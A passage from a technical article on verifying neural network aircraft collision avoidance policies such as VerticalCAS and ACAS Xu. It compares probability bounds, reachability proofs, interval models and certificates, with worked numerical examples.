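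Taking the worst case in each cell can cause a further problem. If the imaginary opponent can keep the system moving between two cells forever, each cell's value depends on the other's. Both values can then stay at 1, a valid but useless bound, however many sweeps the computer runs, even if the system never fails. Haddad and Monmege avoid this by merging such groups of states before they start. An analyst who has candidate values from another source can also check them with a single sweep. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) shows that if one more worst-case update raises none of the values, they are a proved upper bound.

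## Tightening the bound for VerticalCAS

Splitting cells only where the advisory changes gives a bound of 1.0, which is useless. Smaller cells everywhere would lower the bound but would take much more computation. The cell with the highest final bound is 7.8 ft high and 0.78 ft/s wide in each vertical rate. A uniform grid that fine would need about 134 million cells for each previous advisory at each second of the countdown, or 48 billion in all. Katz and colleagues split cells during the probability calculation, using the values already computed to find where precision mattered.

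### Two tests for splitting a cell

The first test targets worst-case transition error. For each advisory and each outcome, the program takes the highest and lowest values among the cells that the outcome could reach. The *transition range* of a cell is the largest difference it finds:

$$R_T(c) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_c} \max_i \left[ \max_{c' \in \mathcal{C}'_{a,i}} U(c') - \min_{c' \in \mathcal{C}'_{a,i}} U(c') \right].$$

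If this range exceeds a threshold the analyst chose, the program splits the cell, unless it is already at the minimum size. In the toy world with the pit, the differences for the four outcomes of one action are 0, 0.10, 0.01 and 0.02, so the transition range is 0.10.

The second test targets policy overapproximation error. Write $U_a(c)$ for the value the cell would have if the network gave advisory $a$ throughout it. The *action range* is

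$$R_A(c) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_c} U_a(c) - \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}_c} U_a(c).$$

In the earlier one-step example, "climb" gave 0.2 and "clear of conflict" gave 0.67, so the action range was 0.47. When a cell fails this test, the program splits the cell and runs the verifier again on the pieces, because some pieces may have fewer possible advisories.

A cell with several possible advisories can still pass both tests. If the intruder is 5,000 ft away vertically with ten seconds left, no advisory can lead to an NMAC, so splitting the cell would not tighten the bound.

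In a cell that passes both tests, the worst-case assumptions raise the value by at most the sum of the two thresholds each second, but these errors accumulate. With a transition threshold of 0.5, a value could climb from 0 to 1 in two seconds. Even with both thresholds at 0.005, the total error over 40 seconds could reach 40 × 0.01 = 0.4, and cells that reach the minimum size without passing can add more. Marzari and colleagues describe how methods that compute which states a system can reach also become more conservative as the time horizon grows. Low thresholds therefore tend to give a tighter bound, but they do not show how close it is to the true probability.

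### Results with the intruder's descent rate fixed

Katz and colleagues first tried the tests on a smaller problem, in which the intruder always descends at 90 ft/s. This removes one continuous variable and the intruder's random accelerations, but keeps the same networks. They chose a fast descent because most of the over-approximation error in their first experiments seemed to occur at high vertical rates.

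The table shows the highest bound at $\tau = 40$ for each setting. The times are for the probability calculation on five cores of a 4.2 GHz processor.

| Transition threshold | Action threshold | Cells | Time | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not used | not used | 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | not used | 690,000 | 218 s | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | not used | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| 0.005 | not used | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
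| 0.005 | 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

Most of the improvement came from the transition test. Lowering its threshold from 0.1 to 0.005 cut the bound by a factor of 12 and used about four times as many cells. Adding the action test lowered the bound by only another 12 percent and took four times as long. Katz and colleagues suggest that this test added little because they had already split the cells where the advisory changes.

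The program concentrated the new cells where the aircraft were on course to meet. An intruder that descends at 90 ft/s will meet an ownship in level flight if it starts 900 ft above with 10 seconds left, or 3,600 ft above with 40 seconds left. The program packed small cells into a band around the line through these points and left most other cells unsplit. At a threshold of 0.5, it split cells only near $\tau = 0$. As the threshold fell, the band extended to earlier in the encounter.

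The last run used about 5 percent as many cells as a uniform grid of the minimum size, which would have 236 million. That grid would give the lowest bound at this minimum size, because splitting a cell never raises the bound. Katz and colleagues don't report running it, although it would take about 11 hours at the speed of the 1,546-second run. The result would show how much of the 0.0268 comes from stopping at the chosen thresholds.

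### Results for the full model

The full model lets the intruder's vertical rate vary again. Katz and colleagues report four bounds for encounters that start at $\tau = 40$:

| Starting states | Bound |
|---|---|
| Both aircraft in level flight | 0.0473 |
| Ownship climbing at 60 ft/s, intruder in level flight | 0.0462 |
| Both aircraft climbing at 60 ft/s | 0.0437 |
| All states | 0.0605 |

The first three rows cover every altitude difference, but only when the previous advisory is "clear of conflict". They describe how the encounter starts, and both aircraft can change their vertical rates afterwards. For an encounter that starts in level flight after some other advisory, the published guarantee is 0.0605.

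The calculation took about ten days on nine cores of a 2.2 GHz processor. To keep it manageable, Katz and colleagues gradually raised the action threshold during the run, which allowed more policy overapproximation error in the later stages. They expect that more computing power would give a tighter bound.

The maximum of 0.0605 occurs in the cell used as an example in earlier sections, where the intruder starts about 660 ft below the ownship and both aircraft are descending fast. If neither aircraft accelerated, the ownship would pass through the intruder's altitude after about 30 seconds and be 180 to 250 ft below it when $\tau$ reached zero. That would not be an NMAC, but fairly small changes in vertical rate could cause one.

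The bound for the full model is more than twice the 0.0268 from the smaller problem. The full model has a randomly accelerating intruder and many more starting states, and Katz and colleagues changed the action threshold during the run. The two figures alone don't show how much each difference contributed.

### Comparison with simulation and the original table

Katz and colleagues compared their bounds with the results of 1,000 simulations from each of a range of starting states, and with failure probabilities they calculated for the original lookup table. Both comparisons used the same dynamics model as the bounds. The published comparisons cover the level-flight case and the two climbing cases.

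All three methods found high failure probabilities in the same parts of the state space. The network's bounds were slightly higher than the table's probabilities, and the region of high probability was slightly larger than in the simulations. For level flight, Katz and colleagues also plotted the highest probability at each value of $\tau$. They describe the bound as tight because it was never below the other two curves and stayed close to them.

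Their plot supports that description better near $\tau = 0$, where the probabilities are large, than at $\tau = 40$. Its vertical axis runs from 0 to 1, so a gap of 0.02 would be hard to see, even though it would be more than 40 percent of the 0.0473 bound. They give no figures for the simulated or table probabilities at $\tau = 40$.

A thousand runs per state also leave a wide margin of error. Suppose 40 of 1,000 encounters from some level-flight state end in an NMAC, and the bound for that state is 0.0473. The 95 percent interval for the true probability is 0.029 to 0.054, so the bound could be exact or too high by as much as 0.018. If 4,000 of 100,000 encounters ended in an NMAC, the interval would narrow to 0.039 to 0.041, and the bound would be too high by about 0.006 to 0.009.

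The simulations were still worth running, because a simulated probability clearly above the bound would have revealed a mistake in the proof or the software. But they covered only some of the starting states, so their agreement with the bound does not guarantee that it holds for all of them. The table's interpolated probabilities are not guaranteed either.

Under the same dynamics, the table's failure probabilities are similar to the network's bounds, so the network's mistakes in imitating the table are unlikely to be the main reason the bounds are high.

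### How much of the bound is slack

The true worst-case probability at $\tau = 40$ could be close to the bound of 0.0605 or far below it. The published results are not enough to determine how much of the bound is slack, which a better analysis would remove, and how much comes from real failures under a pessimistic pilot model.

The bound may be loose in the worst cell. This cell lies at high vertical rates, where Katz and colleagues found most of the over-approximation error, and none of their published comparisons with simulation includes it. It is also at the edge of the model, so the bound depends partly on how the software treats an ownship that accelerates beyond 100 ft/s.

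Large cells can make a bound much looser. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023) gives an example in which a system must stay within a safe region for ten steps. The proved lower bound on the probability of staying safe was 0.756 with cells 0.1 wide and 0.975 with cells 0.02 wide. The smaller cells thus reduced the upper bound on the probability of failure from 0.244 to 0.025 for the same system.

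The pilot model is pessimistic about flight under a "clear of conflict" advisory as well as about wrong-way responses. Each second under that advisory, the ownship has a two in three chance of accelerating up or down at $g/3$. After ten seconds, its vertical rate will typically have changed by about 28 ft/s, or 1,700 ft/min, far more than an airliner's would in cruise.

Even so, wrong-way responses do not make a failure probability of several percent unavoidable. Suppose both aircraft start in level flight at the same altitude with 40 seconds left, and the ownship receives "climb at 1,500 ft/min or more" every second. Its average acceleration is

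$$0.5 \times \frac{g}{3} + 0.3 \times \frac{g}{2} - 0.2 \times \frac{g}{3} = \frac{g}{4},$$

or about 8 ft/s². It would typically reach the limit of 100 ft/s after about 13 seconds and climb roughly 3,000 ft by the end. The intruder's random accelerations would typically move it only about 500 ft. An NMAC would require an extraordinary run of bad luck.

So if the network actually fails in several percent of encounters from such states, its choice of advisories must be part of the reason. It probably delays alerts while the danger is uncertain because alerts are penalized. If the ownship then responds the wrong way, it has less time to recover.

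Four more calculations would help to separate these causes:

1. Simulate 100,000 encounters from states in the worst cell, and from other cells with high bounds. This takes about 11 billion multiplications per starting state, which is seconds of work for an ordinary computer. Fresh simulations should then confirm the highest results, because the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. The difference between 0.0605 and a confirmed probability would limit how much of the bound could be slack.
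2. Run the backward calculation with a minimum in place of each maximum, and give the value 1 only to cells that lie entirely inside the NMAC region. This produces a proved lower bound for each cell.
3. Repeat the bound and the simulations with a milder pilot model, for example one with 5 percent wrong-way responses and steadier flight when there is no alert. The sets of possible advisories would not change, because they depend only on the network. Katz and colleagues list other response models as future work.
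4. Run the calculation with the safest of the nine advisories in each cell instead of the network's choice. If the resulting bound were much lower than 0.0605, slack or the network's own decisions would have to account for the difference, since both calculations would use the same pilot model.

In *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026) computed both upper and lower bounds for other neural network policies, on planning tasks such as stacking blocks that may fall onto a table. For one small network, their program took 18 seconds to place the worst-case failure probability between 0.37 and 0.41. It brought the two bounds within 0.05 of each other on 16 of 32 tasks. On some of the others, the upper bound was still 1 when the program ran out of time or memory. Their method requires states made of whole numbers, so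 it does not apply directly to VerticalCAS.

### The error that the calculation exposed

The analysis exposed an error in the bounds of the process that generated the network's policy. Katz and colleagues write that the method detected the error easily, but they do not describe it further.

Simulation could miss an error of this kind. Suppose engineers optimized the table only for vertical rates up to 60 ft/s, but the network accepts rates up to 100 ft/s. Its advisories above 60 ft/s could be poor. Few realistic encounters involve such rates, so random sampling could easily miss the resulting NMACs. The backward calculation assigns a value to every cell, so an engineer would see a patch of high values at the edges.

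Katz and colleagues suggest using the results to find regions where the policy needs adjustment. An engineer who finds such a region should simulate encounters from it before changing the network, because the probability bound there could be high only because it is loose.

### Later work on VerticalCAS

As of December 2026, 0.0605 appears to be the tightest published bound for these networks. The study also appeared in a 2023 journal issue with the same figures. Katz's thesis defence, *Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis* (2023), presented the method again without a tighter bound. Vinzent and colleagues call research on verifying neural policies in systems with random behavior "scarce".

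Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) later analyzed larger vertical collision avoidance networks, with six hidden layers of 45 units, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. They considered intruders in level flight, excluded "clear of conflict", and looked for any other advisory that could lead to an avoidable NMAC. They proved there was none when the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend", but found counterexamples for the other six previous advisories. In one, the network reverses a climb into a descent, and an NMAC follows six seconds later. These results do not include probabilities, so they cannot tighten or contradict the 0.0605 bound.

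In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) trained new networks on the VerticalCAS table and stored the correct advisory wherever a network got it wrong. The combined system matches the table exactly at every grid point, about four million for each previous advisory. But the grid has only 65 altitudes across 16,000 ft, an average spacing of 250 ft, and the guarantee does not cover states between the points. Matching the table would probably not lower the failure probability much, since Katz and colleagues found similar probabilities for the table and the network.

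Other recent work addresses parts of the problem. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) and *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) use vertical collision avoidance to study how well test data cover the states in which a system is meant to operate. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) computes guaranteed ranges for the probability that an ACAS Xu network satisfies a safety property, but only for a single decision.

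## Other formal methods and what they prove

The backward calculation for VerticalCAS requires an exact probability for every acceleration and a stored value for every cell. Some formal methods avoid one of these requirements, but they prove different things. Reachability analysis can prove that an NMAC is impossible, while interval models and certificates bound its probability. Other methods bound the probability that a single advisory is wrong.

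### Proving that no NMAC can occur

Reachability analysis finds every state that an encounter could reach if the accelerations stay within fixed limits. If none of those states is an NMAC, the failure probability is zero for every starting state covered, however likely or unlikely each acceleration is. Julian and Kochenderfer applied this method to the 2019 VerticalCAS networks, which assume an intruder in level flight. Their algorithm works forward in time:

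1. Start with the set of all cells at $\tau = 40$.
2. For each cell in the set, use ReluVal to find the advisories the network could give there.
3. For each of those advisories, compute the region the aircraft could reach one second later with any acceleration inside the limits.
4. Collect every cell that overlaps one of these regions. These cells are the new set.
5. Repeat until $\tau = 0$. If the set then contains an NMAC cell, the proof has failed.

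At each step they also add the cells with the largest altitude differences, because an intruder could arrive from above or below with less than 40 seconds left. After $\tau = 0$ they continue updating the set until it stops changing, because two aircraft flying the same course at the same speed could stay close horizontally. If the set contains no NMAC cell when it stops changing, no later step can add one.

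To see what step 3 involves, suppose the intruder is 500 to 510 ft below the ownship, which is climbing at 10 to 11 ft/s and may accelerate upward at 7.2 to 17.2 ft/s². One second later, the intruder is 513.6 to 529.6 ft below, and the ownship is climbing at 17.2 to 28.2 ft/s. But some combinations in those ranges are impossible. A stronger acceleration increases both the gap and the climb rate, so the widest gap cannot occur with the slowest climb. Julian and Kochenderfer remove such combinations with an identity that holds for any acceleration when the intruder is level:

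$$2h' + \dot h_0' = 2h - \dot h_0.$$

In this example the right-hand side lies between −1,031 and −1,010. Combining the widest gap with the slowest climb would give −1,042, which is outside this range, so the analysis can discard that combination. Without this step, the computed reachable region would grow faster than the real one.

The limits start from a baseline. Under "clear of conflict" the ownship may accelerate at up to 3 ft/s² in either direction. After an instruction to climb or descend, it accelerates at exactly 12.2 ft/s² in the advised direction, or 13.4 ft/s² if the instruction is a strengthened one, until it reaches the required rate. Julian and Kochenderfer then widened every limit by $\delta$ on both sides:

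| Widening $\delta$ (ft/s²) | Smallest separation at $\tau = 0$ | Smallest separation once the set stops changing | No NMAC proved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 ft | 530 ft | yes |
| 1 | 375 ft | 530 ft | yes |
| 2 | 215 ft | 510 ft | yes |
| 3 | 200 ft | 510 ft | yes |
| 4 | 113 ft | 420 ft | yes |
| 5 | 101 ft | 420 ft | yes |
| 6 | 12 ft | – | no |

The proof succeeds at 5 ft/s² with a margin of 1 ft. The failure at 6 ft/s² doesn't show that an NMAC can occur, because the reachable set is an over-approximation and the 12 ft may come from the cell size. ReluVal needed 5.5 hours of processor time to find the possible advisories in 653,600 cells for each of the nine networks.

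The same method was harder to apply to HorizontalCAS, a companion system that advises turns, and needed 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time. With no widening of the permitted turn rates, Julian and Kochenderfer proved that the aircraft stay at least 1,046 ft apart, but a slight widening made an NMAC reachable. They then retrained the networks with a lower penalty for alerting. The new networks tolerated a widening of 0.2 degrees per second but alerted more often. The proof also required the intruder to be slower than the ownship, because in the over-approximated model an equally fast intruder could chase the ownship into an NMAC.

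### Why improbable maneuvers defeat the proof

The proof of no NMACs and the bound of 0.0605 do not conflict, because the 2021 model includes accelerations that the proof excludes. In the proof with $\delta = 5$, a pilot told to climb always accelerates upward, at 7.2 ft/s² or more. The 2021 model gives that pilot a 20 percent chance each second of accelerating downward at 10.7 ft/s². To include that response, $\delta$ would have to be about 23. The 2021 model also allows accelerations of 10.7 ft/s² under "clear of conflict", compared with 8 ft/s² in the proof, and its intruder accelerates.

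Reachability has no way to discount a maneuver for being unlikely. Suppose nine seconds remain, both aircraft are in level flight, and the intruder is 530 ft above and stays level. The ownship receives "descend at 1,500 ft/min or more" throughout. If it accelerates upward at $g/3$ in all nine seconds, it climbs 435 ft and ends 95 ft below the intruder, which is an NMAC. If it accelerates downward in even one of those seconds, the aircraft stay more than 100 ft apart. The failure probability is

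$$0.2^9 = \frac{1}{1{,}953{,}125} \approx 0.0000005.$$

A reachability analysis that includes the wrong-way response would reject this state, just as it would reject a state where failure was certain. The analysis can prove this state safe only if the model excludes that response.

An analyst who knows how often aircraft exceed the limits can turn the proof into a probability bound. If no NMAC can occur within the limits, the probability of an NMAC is at most the probability that some acceleration exceeds them. If the chance of exceeding them is 0.0001 each second, the union bound gives at most $40 \times 0.0001 = 0.004$ for the whole encounter. With the 2021 pilot model, the bound is too loose to be useful. Over 40 seconds of climb or descend advisories, the chance of no wrong-way response is $0.8^{40}$, or about 0.0001, so the bound would be about 0.9999.

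### Unsafe encounters for the ACAS Xu networks

A failed reachability proof doesn't show whether the system is unsafe. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, used a method that can prove a system either safe or unsafe. They studied the 45 prototype networks that researchers use as a benchmark for neural network verifiers. They assumed perfect sensors, an ownship that follows every turn advisory exactly and immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed, all of which favor the system.

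The method starts from the NMACs and works backward. It divides all possible NMAC states into small sets, each covering a range of positions, speeds and headings. The ownship turns at a constant rate during each second, so the method can compute exactly where it was one second earlier. It keeps only the earlier states in which the network would have given the advisory that leads to the NMAC. It repeats this step until no earlier states remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, which is outside the system's range. An ordinary encounter can end in an NMAC if and only if at least one backward path reaches that distance.

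To find out which advisory the network gives, Bak and Tran round each state to a grid before it enters the network. Only a finite number of inputs are then possible, so a computer can run the network on each one and does not need a verifier. This works for a network of any size or type, provided it has few inputs. However, the resulting proof applies to a system that includes the rounding step. (Rounding would also extend the Safety Nets guarantee, which covers only grid points, to the states between them.)

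When the rounded system had an unsafe path, Bak and Tran made the grid finer and tried again. They prove that this process eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a failure in the original one. For ACAS Xu, it found encounters in which the original, unrounded networks led the ownship into an NMAC. With a narrower range of ownship speeds, they could prove the rounded system safe.

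Pilot error and sensor noise can't explain these NMACs, because the model has neither. Both aircraft fly at up to 1,200 ft/s, so they need at least 25 seconds to close a gap of 60,760 ft, which leaves ample time to turn away from an intruder on a straight course. The advisories must therefore be at fault. But the result doesn't show how common such encounters are, and a single unsafe path could be extremely rare.

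### General-purpose reachability tools

Researchers compare reachability tools for neural network controllers in an annual competition called ARCH-COMP. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 benchmarks, one of which uses a small version of VerticalCAS. One of the tools, CROWN-Reach, follows a system over time by extending α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verifier competition.

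The VerticalCAS benchmark covers far fewer encounters than the 2019 proof. The intruder starts 129 to 133 ft below the ownship with $\tau = 25$, and the ownship descends at one of four exact rates. The full benchmark lets the pilot choose among several accelerations each second. For tools that can't handle all the choices efficiently, the organizers allow a fixed rule, which picks either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the ownship closer to the intruder. The three tools that attempted the benchmark all used such a rule:

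| Initial descent rate | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | proved safe | proved safe |
| 22.5 ft/s | proved safe | violation found |
| 25.5 ft/s | violation found | violation found |
| 28.5 ft/s | violation found | violation found |

CORA and CROWN-Reach produced all eight results, each in less than half a second. JuliaReach produced the four for the middle acceleration.

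A violation in this benchmark means that the aircraft are less than 100 ft apart vertically at one of the first ten steps. They still have at least 15 seconds before they meet horizontally, so a violation is not an NMAC as defined here. No network could avoid the violations at the two fastest descent rates, so these don't reveal a defect in the advisories. If the ownship starts 129 ft above the intruder, descending at 25.5 ft/s, the aircraft are 99.5 ft apart after two seconds even if the ownship immediately begins the strongest climb the benchmark allows.

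Other benchmarks give a better idea of the tools' limits. In one, a network must bring a quadrotor drone with 12 state variables to a target height within five seconds. CORA proved that it does in 33 seconds, and CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers shrank each range of starting values to a hundredth of its original width. No network in the competition has more than 1,000 units or more than five hidden layers, and Sasaki and colleagues report that the set of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025. CORA and JuliaReach also needed custom code for VerticalCAS because they don't support systems that switch between networks.

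### Models with probability intervals

Reachability uses no probabilities, while the VerticalCAS bound requires exact ones. Between them lies the *interval Markov decision process*, which gives a range for each transition probability. If the probability of moving from cell $c$ to cell $c'$ after advisory $a$ lies between $\underline{P}(c' \mid c,a)$ and $\overline{P}(c' \mid c,a)$, the recursion for an upper bound is

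$$U(c) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_c} \; \max_{\gamma} \sum_{c'} \gamma(c')\, U(c'),$$

where $\gamma$ can be any set of probabilities that stay within the ranges and add up to 1. To find the worst one, the computer first gives every cell its minimum probability. It then hands out the remaining probability to the cells in order of their values, starting with the highest and filling each to its maximum.

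These ranges are useful when the random disturbance is continuous, such as a wind gust with a bell-shaped distribution. The analyst divides the possible gusts into slices and calculates the probability of each. The minimum for $c'$ is the total probability of the slices that carry every state of $c$ into $c'$. The maximum is the total for the slices that could carry at least one state there. The analyst can also estimate the ranges from flight data, but the result then depends on a confidence level.

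Ranges are also needed when a network chooses its actions at random, the case that the 2022 method of Bacci and Parker covers. Suppose a network advises "climb" with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, depending on the state, and otherwise advises "clear of conflict". If the worst values after these advisories are 0.1 and 0.5, the analysis has to assume the lowest probability of "climb":

$$0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.26.$$

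The earlier method, in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses exact probabilities because its policies are deterministic. Bacci and Parker tested it on two standard control problems, a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart, with networks of three hidden layers of 64 units. Each command had a 20 percent chance of executing twice. Computing upper bounds on the probability of failure within seven steps took about 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 for the pole. For the pendulum, the bound was zero in some regions of starting states, and 50 rounds of refinement enlarged the area proved safe.

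Seven steps is much shorter than a 40-second encounter. Their program follows boxes of states forward from the start instead of using a fixed grid. A box splits wherever the network's command changes, and each piece produces a new box for every random outcome, so the number of boxes can multiply with every step. The pendulum model reached about 225,000 boxes. The number could grow much faster in VerticalCAS, which has nine random outcomes each second. A fixed grid prevents this growth because boxes from different paths fall into the same cells, but the bound then includes the worst-case transition errors described earlier.

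### Tighter models from 2025

Intervals can discard information that the analyst already has. Suppose the ownship is equally likely to climb or descend in the next second. If it climbs, it reaches cell A or cell B, with values 0.4 and 0.3. If it descends, it reaches cell C or cell D, with values 0.1 and 0. Each cell has a probability between 0 and 0.5, so the interval model can put half the probability on A and half on B:

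$$0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.35.$$

But the ownship can't reach A or B when it descends. Choosing the worst cell separately for each outcome gives a lower bound:

$$0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.25.$$

Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, use the second calculation, which they call a set-valued model. They prove that its bounds are never looser than those of an interval model with the same division of the states and disturbances, even if the interval model has extra intervals for groups of cells. The set-valued model also takes less computation than general interval models, which require solving an optimization problem for each cell and action.

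They tested the models on three control problems and measured the average gap between the proved upper and lower bounds on the probability of success. For a vehicle with three state variables and the finest division of the disturbances, the gap was 0.497 with intervals and 0.260 with sets. For a system that controls the temperature of four rooms, the gap was 0.150 with intervals and 0.021 with sets. The set-valued calculation for the four rooms took about seven minutes, compared with one minute for the ordinary interval model and 110 minutes for the one with extra intervals. All the models needed about 12 times as many cells for each additional room.

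The set-valued recursion has the same form as the one Katz and colleagues used in 2021, which also takes the worst cell for each outcome and adds up the results. VerticalCAS has only nine possible outcomes each second, with exact probabilities, so their analysis already has the tighter structure. Replacing their analysis with an interval model could not tighten the bound of 0.0605.

### Certificates

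A *certificate* is a function whose properties prove a bound without a table of cells. To bound the probability of failure within $T$ steps, the analyst looks for a function $B$ that assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions:

- $B(s) \ge 0$ for every state.
- $B(s) \ge 1$ for every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, the average value of $B$ one step later is at most $B(s) + c$, for some fixed $c \ge 0$.

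Such a function proves that

$$p(s_0) \le B(s_0) + cT.$$

To see why, follow an encounter that starts in $s_0$ and freeze it if it reaches an unsafe state. The average value of $B$ rises by at most $c$ each step, so after $T$ steps it is at most $B(s_0) + cT$. At that point, $B$ is at least 1 in every encounter that has failed and at least 0 in all the others. The average of $B$ is therefore at least the probability of failure. If $B(s_0) = 0.01$, $c = 0.0005$ and $T = 40$, the failure probability is at most

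$$0.01 + 0.0005 \times 40 = 0.03.$$

If $B$ is at most 0.01 throughout $S_0$, the same bound holds for every starting state in the set.

It is possible to check a simple certificate by hand. Suppose the vertical gap between two aircraft starts at 500 ft and grows or shrinks by 10 ft each second, with equal probability. Failure means that the gap falls to 100 ft or less within 40 seconds. Take

$$B(h) = \left(\frac{500-h}{400}\right)^2.$$

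This function is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever the gap is 100 ft or less. It starts at zero and its average rises by exactly $(10/400)^2 = 0.000625$ each second, so the probability of failure within 40 seconds is at most $40 \times 0.000625 = 0.025$.

The bound is correct but very loose. The gap reaches 100 ft only if it shrinks in all 40 seconds, which has a probability of about one in a trillion. A different certificate function could give a much lower bound. The best certificate is the failure probability $p$ itself, which meets the conditions with $c = 0$, but analysts who could compute $p$ would not need a certificate.

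The values Katz and colleagues calculated for the VerticalCAS cells also form a certificate with $c = 0$, because they are never negative, they equal 1 in NMAC cells, and the average value one second later is never higher than the current value. These values fill an enormous table, but other certificates can be a short formula or a small neural network.

When $c = 0$, $B$ is called a supermartingale, and the bound holds however long the system runs. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that requiring $c = 0$ can be too strict. If a system has bell-shaped random disturbances and must stay in a bounded region, it will almost certainly leave that region eventually, so no certificate with $c = 0$ can prove anything useful. Allowing $B$ to rise a little makes it possible to prove safety for a limited time,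 but the bound then grows with every step. In the example with 0.01 and 0.0005, it reaches 1 after 1,980 seconds, or 33 minutes.

### Training a network as a certificate

For systems with polynomial dynamics, Cao and colleagues explain, convex optimization can search for a polynomial certificate. This does not directly suit a policy that a neural network computes, because its advisories change abruptly. An alternative is to train a second network as the certificate. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes this as a loop between two programs:

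1. The learner trains a network on a finite sample of states, with a penalty wherever it breaks one of the conditions.
2. The verifier searches the whole state space for a point where the network still breaks a condition.
3. If the verifier finds such a point, the learner adds it to the sample and trains again.
4. If the verifier proves that no such point exists, the network is a valid certificate.

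The proof depends only on the verifier, so the training doesn't have to be reliable. A badly trained network will fail the check or give a loose bound, but it can't produce a false guarantee unless the verifier is wrong.

Abate presents certificates as a way to avoid the huge tables that finite abstractions need. The third condition can still be hard to check. For VerticalCAS, a verifier would have to consider the policy network together with nine copies of the certificate network, one for each possible outcome. If the loop never finishes, the analyst cannot tell whether no suitable certificate exists or the learner failed to find one.

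Some researchers replace the verifier with a statistical test on the training samples, so the method can handle larger systems and does not need a known model. The guarantee is then based on samples and has a confidence level.

### The probability of a single wrong output

Some tools calculate the probability that a network obeys a rule when its inputs are random. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* does this for inputs with a bell-shaped distribution. It divides the input space into boxes and uses a verifier to sort them into three groups: those where the network always obeys the rule, those where it always breaks it, and those that are undecided. The total probability of the first group is a lower bound on the probability that the network obeys the rule, and 1 minus the total probability of the second group is an upper bound. The program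 keeps splitting the most probable undecided box, using sampled points to place the cuts near the boundary between good and bad outputs.

The developers tested it on nine ACAS Xu networks with a rule that forbids "clear of conflict". For one network, it took 47 seconds to show that the probability of obeying the rule was between 0.985 and 1. For another, the probability was between 0.923 and 0.972, so that network provably breaks the rule with a probability of at least 0.028. An older tool, ProbStar, gave wider ranges for all nine networks, and repeatedly halving the boxes did not finish within two hours for any of them.

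Like the step-wise checks described earlier, the calculation that gives 0.028 covers a single decision and does not model aircraft dynamics, so the result is not the probability of an NMAC. The inputs also come from a distribution that the analyst chose, whereas the states in a real encounter depend on what the network advised a few seconds earlier.

Adding up the probabilities over an encounter doesn't solve this. For the first network, the probability of a wrong output is at most about 0.015, so over 40 decisions the union bound on the probability of at least one wrong output is about 0.6. This bound holds only if the chosen distribution is right for every second, and it is still not a bound on the probability of an NMAC. These tools are better suited to a narrower question, such as how often sensor noise around a known state would make the network give the wrong advisory.

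### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mainly on what the analyst can justify assuming about the aircraft. If their acceleration has firm limits, for example because an autopilot carries out the advisories, reachability gives the strongest result. If rare wrong responses are possible, the analyst needs a method that accounts for their probability. With few state variables and a finite number of outcomes, the backward calculation is a good first choice. Certificates become more attractive as the number of variables grows and a table of cells becomes too large.

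| Method | What it can prove | What it assumes | How it scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward calculation (Katz and colleagues) | $p(s) \le u$ for every state in $S_0$ | exact outcome probabilities | cells multiply with each state variable; ten days for the full VerticalCAS model |
| Forward reachability (Julian and Kochenderfer) | no NMAC from any state in $S_0$ | firm limits on every acceleration | cells multiply with each state variable; 5.5 hours of verifier time for VerticalCAS with a level intruder |
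| Backward reachability with rounding (Bak and Tran) | no NMAC in the rounded system, or a real example of failure | ideal sensors and responses; an intruder that flies straight | handles any size of network, but only a few inputs |
| Interval and set-valued models (Bacci and Parker; Gracia and Lahijanian) | $p(s) \le u$ for every state in $S_0$ | ranges for the transition probabilities, or exact probabilities for groups of disturbances | cells multiply with each state variable; sets give tighter bounds than intervals |
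| Certificates (Cao and colleagues; Abate) | $p(s_0) \le B(s_0) + cT$ | a known dynamics model and a proof that $B$ meets the conditions | no table of cells, but the search may fail and the check is harder for larger networks |
| Single-output verification | a range for the probability of one wrong output | a distribution of inputs; no dynamics | one to seven minutes for each ACAS Xu network; boxes multiply with each input in the worst case |

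## Checking the assumptions behind a guarantee

Whichever method an analyst chooses, the proof applies to a model, and real aircraft may behave differently. The assumed probabilities may be wrong, or the model may leave out important factors such as a slow pilot or a second intruder. Sensors may give the network inaccurate data about the encounter, and the software on the aircraft may not compute exactly what the verifier analyzed. Any of these faults can raise the true failure probability above a correctly proved bound.

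### Slightly wrong probabilities

The *total variation distance* between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of outcomes. For example, the VerticalCAS model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the three possible responses to "climb". If the real probabilities are 0.499, 0.3 and 0.201, the distance is 0.001.

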